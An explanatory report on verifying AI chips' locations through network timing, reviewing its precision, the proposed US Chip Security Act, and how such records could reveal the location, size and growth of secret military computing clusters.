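# How AI chip location verification could expose sensitive data centers and military computing sites

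## What is AI chip location verification, and why could it reveal secret sites?

AI chip location verification means checking where an AI chip is, using evidence that the chip's holder cannot easily falsify. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known come from the American company Nvidia. Operators install them by the thousand in data centers. The usual proposal for verifying a chip's location is to time how quickly it answers messages from servers at known places.

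Governments and researchers would use location verification to enforce export controls and to verify compliance with an international agreement on AI. Both uses require someone to hold evidence of where computing power is. Some of that computing power belongs to armed forces and intelligence services that want to keep its location secret.

### Why states want to know where the chips are

In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) calls advanced GPUs the hardware foundation of modern AI and notes that states seek better access to them than their rivals for geopolitical advantage. Since 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has restricted sales of these GPUs to China and some other countries.

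Smugglers are evading the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed only some of the schemes, and nobody knows what share they missed. There is now little dispute that smuggling happens. Jensen Huang of Nvidia denied in 2025 that there was any evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

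Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, which often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Researcher Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that in a typical smuggling scheme, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that after the first export, BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips will end up.

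Inspectors can visit sites in person, but they can be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines they had already shipped to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

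### How a check runs

Suppose an exporter has sold a GPU to a data center in Malaysia. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The signed reply, called an attestation, is cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and state, and it prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place. The landmark records the round-trip time, from sending its message to receiving the reply.

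Since no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time sets an upper bound on the chip's distance from the landmark. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives this bound as r = ½ρκc, where ρ is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light, and κ is the signal speed in the network as a fraction of c. In optical fiber κ is about two thirds, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds roughly 100 km to the bound. A reply after five milliseconds puts the chip within about 500 km of the landmark.

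The chip's holder can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away than it is, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than physics permits. A quick reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur therefore shows that the chip is near there and not in China. A slow reply to a landmark in Beijing doesn't show that the chip is far from Beijing, because the holder may have delayed it on purpose. This check works only if the key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard theft of the key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

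The verifier is the state, company or other body that receives the result. It may want only an in-country proof, which is evidence that the chip is inside a named country without saying where, or an exclusion proof, which is evidence that the chip is not in a named country. It may also combine several round-trip times with knowledge of the network to make a location estimate, a best guess at the chip's actual position. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a rival scheme based on mobile networks, describes internet landmark schemes as reporting only whether the chip is inside or outside the authorized region. That report can be one word long, but in a simple version of the scheme, whoever computes it sees all the raw measurements, which are the round-trip times, network addresses and landmark identities.

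Cost estimates vary widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Brass and Aarne, who worked out the delay-based proposal in most detail, as estimating that it would need "several dozen" landmarks and cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Adding landmarks makes the check harder to cheat, but it also makes the records more revealing, because a nearby landmark gives a tighter bound on a chip's location. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the bound was 79 km for a chip with a landmark nearby and 298 km for another with no landmark so close.

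### How timing compares with other methods

Remote methods fall into three families:

- **Position reported by the device.** With GPS, a receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and passes it on. This is precise, but the signals do not get through data center walls, and a holder can easily forge them.
- **Position inferred from nearby networks.** Topology-based methods look at which networks the chip connects to and estimate its place from theirs.
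- **Position inferred from delay.** This is the landmark scheme, which many authors call ping-based verification. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges it much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared all three families with physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory management tools. In their 2026 assessment, which Feldgoise explains in Tavenner's interview, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar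 and Grunewald, who rated a partly overlapping list, agree on those two methods but rate mail-in inspections more favorably than CSET does.

| Method | CSET's four criteria | Effectiveness, per Avellar and Grunewald | Access required, per the same authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all | High | Invasive |
| Ping-based check | Meets all | High | Not invasive |
| Returning chips for inspection | Falls short | High | Relatively invasive |
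| Video inspection | Falls short | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| GPS or network topology | Falls short | Not rated | Not rated |

The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not catch more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in ping-based checks and wants inspections to supplement them. One limitation, according to Avellar and Grunewald, is that ping timing reveals little about chips while they sit in a warehouse or shipping container.

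The "not invasive" rating covers only how much access to the facility a check needs. A verifier could also learn about the facility from years of results, and for a secret site that may be the larger intrusion.

### Two uses that need different information

To enforce export controls, a verifier must determine whether each chip has gone to a forbidden country. An in-country proof or an exclusion proof fully answers that question. The verifier does not need to know the city, the building or how many other chips are in the same hall. The check targets smugglers, and it can do some good even if they sometimes evade it, because every evasion costs them money and every anomaly gives investigators a lead.

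Verifying an agreement between rivals requires much more. Scher and Thiergart consider how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to a deal on AI development, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The verifier must first locate the relevant computing power, then confirm that nobody is using it for a forbidden run. Any chips it fails to locate are the main concern, because a well-resourced state could cheat by spreading one large run over several smaller clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that even relatively small data centers may need monitoring.

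They suggest locating the chips once, through declarations and inspections or by watching the fabrication plants, and then tracking them. This requires a chip registry, a record of which chips exist, who owns them and where they should be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likens such a registry to nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping inspectors use to follow uranium and plutonium. Scher and Thiergart say one advantage of on-chip checks is that they might disclose only a chip's general location. But several of the methods they describe for checking what the chips are doing require physical access to the data center, and in those cases disclosing only a general location protects very little.

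Location verification introduced to enforce export controls may later be used to verify international agreements. Avellar and Grunewald present export enforcement as a chance to test mechanisms that could later support such agreements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants the US government to keep location records of exported chips, partly because they could help verify a future treaty. A country that accepts checks against smuggling should therefore not assume that the data will be used only for that purpose.

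### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to put location verification into law is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 alongside a House bill from Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the House's annual defense authorization bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

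Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year from enactment to impose the main duty. Any advanced data center chip that a company exports to a foreign country, or moves within or between foreign countries, would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. Those destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo and any others the Secretary adds. The text allows four kinds of mechanism:

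- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips (the text calls these "attestations", but they are declarations by firms and have nothing to do with cryptographic keys);
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that no diversion has occurred.

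So the Act would permit timing checks but not require them. It also does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches or hardware changes, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Because of that last limit, American military clusters at home would not be covered, and any exposure would affect other countries' sites.

The most important provision for secrecy is optional. The Secretary *may* keep a record of covered chips that includes the location and current end user of each, and may require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. The bill does not define how precise a "location" is. It directs the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks only when developing the enhanced mechanisms that might follow some years later. For the initial rules, it calls for consultation with security and privacy experts and public feedback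 on how to share information securely. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would add work for about ten full-time employees at BIS, which is a small staff if the agency decides to maintain a worldwide register.

Congress had not passed the Act by early December 2026. *Tech* (2026), a July news report on Republican Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the Senate was adding it to the defense bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the bill's managers. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke in November of a developing consensus on limiting chip exports to China. In remarks his office released on 6 December, Banks urged the Senate to pass the defense bill's export-control provisions without delay.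 According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), he described legislation by Cotton and others as "baked into that bill".

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Infeasibility looks like the weaker part of that complaint. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the measures. Keeping foreign customers' trust is a harder problem. Transformer notes that foreign governments that come to distrust tracked chips could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

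### How an anti-smuggling record could give away a military cluster

Suppose that a US ally buys 20,000 accelerators to build a cluster for its signals intelligence agency. The ally is the host state, meaning the state where the checked chips are located. The cluster is a sensitive site, meaning a facility whose location, size or purpose the host state wants to keep secret. Each chip responds to a landmark from time to time to show that it has not gone to China. Any single response is harmless, but 20,000 chips that start responding in the same month, from neighboring network addresses and with nearly identical round-trip times, point to a large new cluster in a particular area. If the record also includes the end user, it may identify the agency or a company that has no obvious need for so much computing power.

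The ally's data center operator can always cut the power or refuse to run the check, but doing so could also expose the site. The June text would let Commerce demand a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't reached a prohibited user, so a site that doesn't respond could end up on a separate list.

Three parties might misuse the data the checks collect, and each would get it in a different way. The first is the verifier, which receives the data lawfully but could use it for another purpose. Under the Chip Security Act, the verifier could be the US government, which an ally might tolerate. Under a treaty, the data might go to the rival from which the host state most wants to hide its clusters.

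The chip's maker, or the maker's government, could gain access to information about a chip's location even when someone else is the verifier. Attestation commonly relies on keys the maker controls and services it runs. According to *5G CATS*, Nvidia's own attestation service confirms the state of a chip's firmware but not its physical location. A company that handles such requests may still see when they arrive and from which network addresses, and its government could then order it to hand over that information. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a method that partly avoids relying on the maker by recognizing each chip from a physical fingerprint instead of a manufacturer's key, but it provides weaker guarantees.

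A thief would have to break into the systems of the verifier, the chip maker or an exporter to get the data. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features would also create new weaknesses in the systems that the chips power. Better security is a reasonable defense against theft, but it does not protect against a verifier or maker that already holds the data lawfully. The host state's surest protection against them is to limit the data they receive.

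## How closely can a timing or signal check locate a chip?

How much a location check reveals about a sensitive site depends first on its precision. A rival would learn almost nothing new from a result that places a chip somewhere in Poland, but one accurate to a hundred metres is nearly an address. Timing checks fall between these extremes and are most precise when a landmark is nearby and the chip responds quickly.

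### The distance bound

In a round-trip time t, the signal covers the distance d between landmark and chip at least twice. If nothing on the route travels faster than v, then 2d ≤ vt, which gives the distance bound:

d ≤ ½vt

In optical fiber, v is about 200 km per millisecond, which gives the earlier figure of 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time. Routers, detours in the cable and the chip's own processing all lengthen t, which loosens the bound but can't make it false.

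One landmark gives a distance but no direction, so its result is a disc on the map whose radius is that distance, d. The disc's area is πd², so a reply that takes a tenth of the time gives a disc with a hundredth of the area.

| Round-trip time | Distance bound | Area of the disc | About the size of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 3.14 million square km | India |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 31,400 square km | Belgium |
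| 0.1 ms | 10 km | 314 square km | Malta |

Very short reply times require a landmark very close to the chip. In the June 2026 tests described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the quickest reply from a machine with an Nvidia B200 GPU took 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km bound mentioned earlier. A circle with that radius covers about 19,600 square km.

The distance bound holds only if signals travel no faster than the verifier assumes. Radio and satellite links carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier accounting for them must allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. IAPS tried this stricter rule on real ping times. The rule would often leave chips near a landmark unable to prove that they were nearby, perhaps in more than half of cases. Hollow-core fiber, in which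 light travels through a gap instead of glass, would raise the same problem, although Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024) noted in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* that it was not yet usable over long distances.

The chip also takes time to sign its reply, probably less than a millisecond according to a forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. Half a millisecond of signing adds 50 km to every bound. The verifier can subtract a typical signing time if signing times hardly vary from chip to chip, but subtracting too much means the chip may be farther away than the bound allows. The B200 test avoided the problem because its landmarks timed unsigned replies from an open network port on the host machine. A check that requires signed replies may therefore give somewhat looser bounds than that test did.

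### Three landmarks around an invented site

Using several landmarks narrows the area much further, because the chip must lie inside every landmark's disc. In an invented example, landmark B is 120 km due east of landmark A, and landmark C is 100 km north of the midpoint between them. A chip in a data center answers A in 0.7 milliseconds, B in 0.8 and C in 1.0, so it must be within 70 km of A, 80 km of B and 100 km of C.

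The discs around A and B overlap in a narrow lens, 30 km wide and about 90 km from north to south. C's disc reaches only as far south as the line between A and B, so it excludes the southern half of the lens. This leaves the verifier with about 900 square km to consider, compared with 15,400 for the smallest of the three discs, even though every landmark is at least 40 km from the site.

The landmarks' directions from the site matter as well as their distances. If all three landmarks had been west of the site, their discs would have overlapped almost completely and the third would have added little. Kohls and Diaz (2021), in *VerLoc*, saw this effect in simulations of a European network. In 95% of the cases where their system failed to confirm that a server was in Spain, in the continent's southwestern corner, the servers measuring it lay mostly in one direction. For Romania, which is more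 central, the figure was 20%.

### From a bound to a location estimate

The bound assumes that signals travel through a straight cable without waiting, but real internet traffic takes indirect routes and is delayed along the way. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km between Moscow and a server in New York, although the two are about 7,500 km apart. It also found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer on average than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A verifier that knows how traffic usually behaves can estimate a location from the likely case instead of the worst case.

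The first step is to calibrate by having landmarks at known locations ping one another, which shows how delay relates to distance. Cho and colleagues took the fastest speed they saw between any two of their 780 landmarks, 153 km per millisecond, as a practical speed limit. Under that limit, a millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of about 77 km instead of 100, which shrinks the disc's area by about 40%. The smaller disc is less certain to contain the chip, because the limit is based on the traffic they observed and a faster route could exist.

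*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) calibrated each landmark separately. For each delay, it plotted the greatest distance at which a server had replied to that landmark that quickly, then joined these points into a curve. The distances below such a curve vary widely. In one landmark's data, servers with a round-trip time of 30 milliseconds were between about 400 and 1,500 km away.

Repeated pings remove some of the noise. Congestion can slow a packet but can't speed it up, so the quickest of many replies comes closest to the undisturbed travel time. Sheng and colleagues used the fastest of 20 pings, and Kohls and Diaz the fastest of 200. A later IAPS design document adopts the 20-ping figure for AI chips and proposes comparing results over hours or days before flagging a chip, to avoid false accusations. The longer record also helps anyone trying to find the site, because a month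 of pings is likely to include quicker replies than a single check.

Kohls and Diaz start with a guessed point on the map. Their software calculates the distance from this point to each landmark and compares it with the distance estimated from the cleaned-up delay. It then moves the point step by step until the overall mismatch is as small as possible.

### How large the errors are

Kohls and Diaz tested their method on Nym, a privacy network with servers in many countries. For 943 European servers, the median distance between the estimated and reported positions was 60 km. The mean was 178 km, because a minority of estimates were badly wrong. Some of that error may come from the reported positions, since operators entered a town name and the researchers used the town's center. In simulations designed to be harder, the median error was 103 km and the method identified the right country 92%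 of the time. Most of the country errors were between small neighboring states.

The system also gives each server a score for how well its delays fit the reported locations. The median error was 55 km for the servers that passed the threshold (about two thirds of the total) and 256 km for those that failed. A rival with the same data could use such a score to choose which estimates to act on.

Sheng and colleagues measured something different. Their "uncertainty" is the greatest distance by which a server could be away from the place it claims, given the calibrated curves, so it behaves more like a bound than like an error. They tested 450 servers in the United States against landmark networks of different sizes:

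| Landmarks | Servers with uncertainty under 100 km | Servers with uncertainty under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

With the same 450 landmarks but the uncalibrated fiber-speed bound, only 67% of servers were located to within 1,000 km. Calibration therefore increased this share more than going from 22 landmarks to 450 did.

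Location estimates are most accurate where there are many landmarks. IAPS cites 2023 work by Ma and colleagues in which the median error was below 10 km with excellent landmark coverage. Some older studies reported street-level accuracy. *Replication*, a 2023 attempt to reproduce two geolocation techniques, argues that such impressive results are a central reason there is still no accurate and complete public dataset of internet locations. In a 2024 review, Cho and colleagues say that estimates are accurate to within tens of kilometres when a few landmarks are near the target. An error of tens of kilometres seems the safer assumption for a site that a verifier has not surrounded with landmarks.

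### Tests on real AI chips

Almost all of these figures come from ordinary servers. The main exception is *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, which located rented GPUs using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices hosted by volunteers. With 168 usable devices, the estimate for the B200 fell within 44 km of the provider's declared data center. With 167 devices, the estimate for an older V100 fell within 270 km of its declared site. Both tests also rejected all 11 false locations. The paper relied on the providers for the GPUs' true positions, so 44 km and 270 km are distances from the claimed sites and may differ from the actual errors.

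A cruder attempt was much less precise. For a machine said to be in Sofia, 30 landmarks gave usable times, and the smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

Two other efforts use the chip's own cryptographic identity, as the proposals for export controls would, but neither has a published error figure. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the timing check has worked on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, that demonstration used servers from Google's commercial hosting service, Cloud Run, as landmarks. Nvidia is building its own version, which times communication with servers that Nvidia runs and should appear first on its Blackwell chips. An Nvidia official says in *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, that the tool will give a sense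 of a chip's location on par with other internet-based services. The error of those services ranges from tens to hundreds of kilometres, so the tool's precision remains unclear. A host state deciding whether to accept the tool would want a measured error for data centers on its own territory.

### Why nearby landmarks matter most

The B200 and the V100 had almost the same number of landmarks, but the estimate for the B200 was six times as close because its nearest landmark was much closer. Adding distant landmarks helps little. According to research that Cho and colleagues cite, one-way travel times above about 30 milliseconds mostly reflect detours, queues and slow connections rather than distance.

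Exposure therefore varies by region. Cho and colleagues drew their landmarks from RIPE Atlas's better-connected devices. In December 2022, Europe had 438 of those 780 devices, while South America had 28 and Africa had 18. With that network, a secret cluster near Frankfurt would be easier to locate than one in central Africa. But a verifier can rent a server in most large cities, so a host state can't count on coverage remaining sparse.

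Checking whether a device could be in a given country takes far fewer landmarks. Cho and colleagues tested whether 559 commercial VPN servers could be in the countries their operators claimed. Fourteen randomly chosen landmarks gave the same answer as the full set of 780 in 90% of cases, and 50 landmarks did so in 95%.

A fairly sparse network of landmarks may be enough for export enforcement, with extra landmarks near sensitive borders. IAPS notes that Kaliningrad in Russia is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a check that places a chip within 100 km of a landmark in Gdansk could not reliably tell the two cities apart. Landmarks placed to do so would also locate any Polish military cluster near Gdansk more closely than the export rules require in the rest of Poland.

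IAPS also sees reasons to want the finest possible resolution. It proposes using location verification to detect large clusters, but considers this impractical if the location result is wider than several kilometres. It suggests that many landmarks close to areas of interest, including several within each city, might allow verification at the level of a single data center. IAPS acknowledges in a footnote that such detail may have drawbacks for privacy and sensitive data. Those drawbacks are severe for a military cluster, because an adversary can use the same precision to find it that a regulator would use to find an undeclared cluster.

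### Satellite and radio methods

IAPS puts the precision of GPS at about 3 to 100 metres in most cases. A device with a good view of the sky can report its position to within about 5 metres, according to APNIC Labs' *Where are you?*, and special equipment with a nearby reference point can narrow this to about a centimetre. GPS can be this precise because satellite signals reach the receiver almost directly, without the detours of internet routing.

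Authenticated satellite signals address the ease of forgery described earlier as a weakness of GPS. Europe's Galileo system offers a service called OSNMA, which adds cryptographic authentication to its navigation messages so that a receiver can check that they came from Galileo. The IAPS design document suggests it as a supplement for data centers near restricted countries, where timing may be too coarse. The chip owner would have to install an antenna. Authentication would give the verifier better grounds to trust the position, though it would not make the position more precise. If the verifier received the coordinates, it could locate a sensitive site to a building, whereas the timing check would have placed it only within a region.

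Nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi routers can also be used to locate a device. The device reports which transmitters it detects, often with signal strengths, and the verifier looks up where they are. IAPS estimates that this is accurate to about 50 to 500 metres in most urban areas, which would usually narrow the search to a few blocks or one data center campus. These methods normally require an antenna, which AI chips don't have, and IAPS considers them too easy for a determined adversary to deceive. They would reveal where a cooperative ally keeps its chips but do little to catch a capable smuggler.

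### Why an honest site is easier to find

An official deciding whether an exporter broke the law needs a distance bound, because it holds even if the chip's owner has tried to mislead the check. Someone looking for a secret cluster can use a location estimate that may be wrong, because they can compare it with other evidence and try again. A host state that judges its exposure only by the bound will therefore underestimate it. In the B200 test, the bound from the nearest landmark was 79 km, but an analyst with all the round-trip times could locate the chip to within 44 km.

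Delay weakens the bounds more than the position estimate. If the operator of the hypothetical data center held back every reply by one millisecond, each bound would grow by 100 km, and the smallest disc would grow from 15,400 to about 90,800 square km. A constant delay has less effect on the estimate because it cancels out when an analyst uses the differences between the landmarks' times, so only irregular delay blurs the position much. Operators who reply promptly give the verifier the best data, while those with something to conceal can blur it to some extent.

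A scheme's rules may push operators to reply quickly. IAPS proposes a hard time limit, beyond which the verifier would treat a chip as possibly being in a restricted country. This makes sense against smugglers, but unless the limit leaves some room, a lawful military site can't delay its replies much for secrecy without coming under suspicion.

### Country, city or building

Whether a distance bound identifies a country depends on how close other countries are. A radius of several hundred kilometres can be enough for a chip in Japan, which is separated from China by sea, but useless for a chip in Singapore, which is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur. Estimates that use nearby landmarks can usually identify the country and often the metropolitan area. Only the satellite and radio methods can narrow the location to a building or campus on their own.

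| Method | Precision | Smallest place it can usually identify |
|---|---|---|
| Distance bound, distant landmarks | Hundreds to thousands of km | A continent, or a large or isolated country |
| Distance bound, landmark within 1 ms | Under 100 km | A country, except near borders |
| Location estimate, moderate coverage | About 50 to 300 km | A country or a region within it |
| Location estimate, dense coverage | Tens of km, or under 10 km at best | A metropolitan area |
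| Cell towers or Wi-Fi | About 50 to 500 m | A campus or a few city blocks |
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 m | A building |

A location estimate accurate only to a metropolitan area can still be enough to find a large cluster. A circle with a radius of 44 km covers about 6,100 square km, which may contain thousands of offices and server rooms but only a handful of buildings with the power and cooling for 20,000 accelerators. If there is only one such building, the estimate effectively identifies it.

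## What would records of many chips reveal that satellites and permits do not?

A location estimate precise enough to reveal a cluster of 20,000 chips may not reveal a much smaller one, which could be in any of many buildings. But an analyst with records of thousands of chips can also work out which ones belong together, who bought them and when they arrived.

### One military cluster among 100,000 chips

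A hypothetical country has 100,000 accelerators, all Nvidia H100s, at five sites. Two cloud companies have 40,000 and 28,000, a telecoms company has 16,000, and a national research center has 12,000. The armed forces keep the other 4,000 in a converted warehouse outside the second-largest city. Every chip takes part in location verification, and a foreign analyst obtains the results, one kind of data at a time.

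At first the analyst has only in-country proofs, each confirming that one chip is in the country. Counting them gives the national total, which is useful for judging a rival's computing power but doesn't separate military chips from civilian ones. Subtracting an estimate of the civilian chips doesn't help much either. If the analyst estimates from satellite images that civilian sites hold 96,000 chips, an error of just 5% is 4,800 chips, more than the whole military cluster.

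Separate counts for each group of chips would reveal much more. IAPS expects regulators to prefer monitoring groups with something in common, such as the same buyer or shipping company, to monitoring individual chips. Results grouped by buyer would show the analyst a batch of exactly 4,000 chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so at 40% of that speed the batch could complete about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them, one of which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and another those above 10²⁵. A rival would therefore have a reason to look into this batch before knowing who owned it.

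IAPS suggests that regulators could treat a large cluster of chips as a possible sign of AI training and roughly estimate the size of the model, which is one reason it wants location checks that can detect such clusters.

Round-trip times show which chips are in the same place. Chips in one hall reach each landmark over the same cables, so their times to ten landmarks are almost identical. An analyst can sort 100,000 lists of these times into five groups without knowing where any of the sites is. Cable detours cause large errors in location estimates, but they have little effect on the grouping because they affect every chip in a hall equally. The analyst can then estimate a location for the smallest group. If the estimate places the site within 50 km of the second-largest city, that still leaves about 7,900 square km to search for a building that needs only 5 MW of power.

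Network addresses narrow the search for a site. Under the protocol in IAPS's later design document, a chip connects to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks within range of the chip's claimed location so they can each measure how long the chip takes to respond. IAPS suggests renting these landmarks from cloud providers, so several companies' equipment might handle the address of a military site.

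The document also recommends checking suspicious results against the network path, domain-name records, databases of internet addresses and information from internet providers. The analyst could use most of these sources to learn which company connects the warehouse to the internet, and the names of routers along the path often include a city. The armed forces could avoid addresses registered to the defense ministry, but hiding that the chips are together would be harder. Most AI accelerators can't run the protocol themselves, so a server's central processor relays their signed messages. If the site sends all this traffic through one gateway, outsiders can see 4,000 chips behind a single address, though not how the hall is laid out.

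A chip registry lists buyers' names. Even if the armed forces bought through a contractor, an analyst could look for the buyer that seems out of place. Suppose there are five buyers, of which two sell cloud services, one runs a phone network and one publishes research. The fifth would stand out if it had several defense contracts and no obvious customers. A registry of buyers would miss a ministry that rents chips from a cloud company, but the record permitted by the Chip Security Act could also include the end user.

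With a year of records, the analyst can follow the project's progress. If 1,000 chips responded in January, 2,500 in June and 4,000 in December, the cluster is growing quickly and has funding. IAPS notes that a sudden change in a chip's usual round-trip time may mean someone has moved it, although a change in the data center's connections could have the same effect. If 500 of the chips had been at the research center in the spring, the analyst would also have evidence that the center works with the armed forces.

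### What silence gives away

IAPS wants regulators to look for chips that never report their location or that stop reporting it. Smuggling would cause such gaps, but so would a military site disconnecting from the internet during an exercise or moving its chips to an isolated network. A single chip that stops reporting is probably in a broken server, but if 4,000 stop in the same hour, they almost certainly share a power supply, a network connection or an operator who decided to disconnect them.

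How much the silence reveals depends on how often ordinary sites go silent. Say the analyst has no registry and gives each of the five sites a one-in-five chance of being the military one. A civilian site has a 1% chance of going silent for a week in any given month, while the military site has a 50% chance. If a particular site then goes silent, the probability that it is the military one is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.93.

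If civilian sites missed checks just as often, the probability would remain 20%. A host state could therefore hide a military site's missed checks better if civilian sites were also allowed to skip checks and regularly did.

Hiding selected sites can reveal which ones are sensitive, as happened with Russia's Yandex Maps. The service blurred places in Israel and Turkey, almost certainly at the two governments' request. A researcher at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) searched the map for blurred patches and listed more than 300 buildings, airfields, bunkers and other sites. FAS's *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* explains that he could then look up the same places on Google Earth, which showed them unblurred at lower resolution. The list included four Israeli Patriot missile batteries that he had previously identified from radar interference, and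 the blurring confirmed that they were military. An exemption for military chips would carry a similar risk if the exempt chips stayed on the registry with their locations left blank.

### What outsiders already know about large campuses

Much of what chip records would reveal about the four civilian sites is already public. The research organization Epoch AI publishes a database of AI data centers. At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*), and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% (*AI data centers*). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an estimate of 46% for 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

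The researchers start with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In one case, they knew only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. In satellite images, they found a large area of freshly cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

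The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's size:

computing equipment's power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches the figure implied by a permit.

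Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the invented state's largest campus, that would mean 29,000 to 56,000 chips, and uncertainty about which chips are inside would widen the range. A registry would give the exact number and model. Epoch AI trusts calculations based on a known number of chips more than those based on cooling equipment, but it rarely has that number.

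American data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Permits are less helpful in places that don't publish them.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, China, that by August 2026 had an estimated 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The researchers concluded that buildings were operating partly from colored streaks that moving fans left in satellite images and, at one building, from cars parked outside. They used a local government notice about another building's completion to estimate when it would open.

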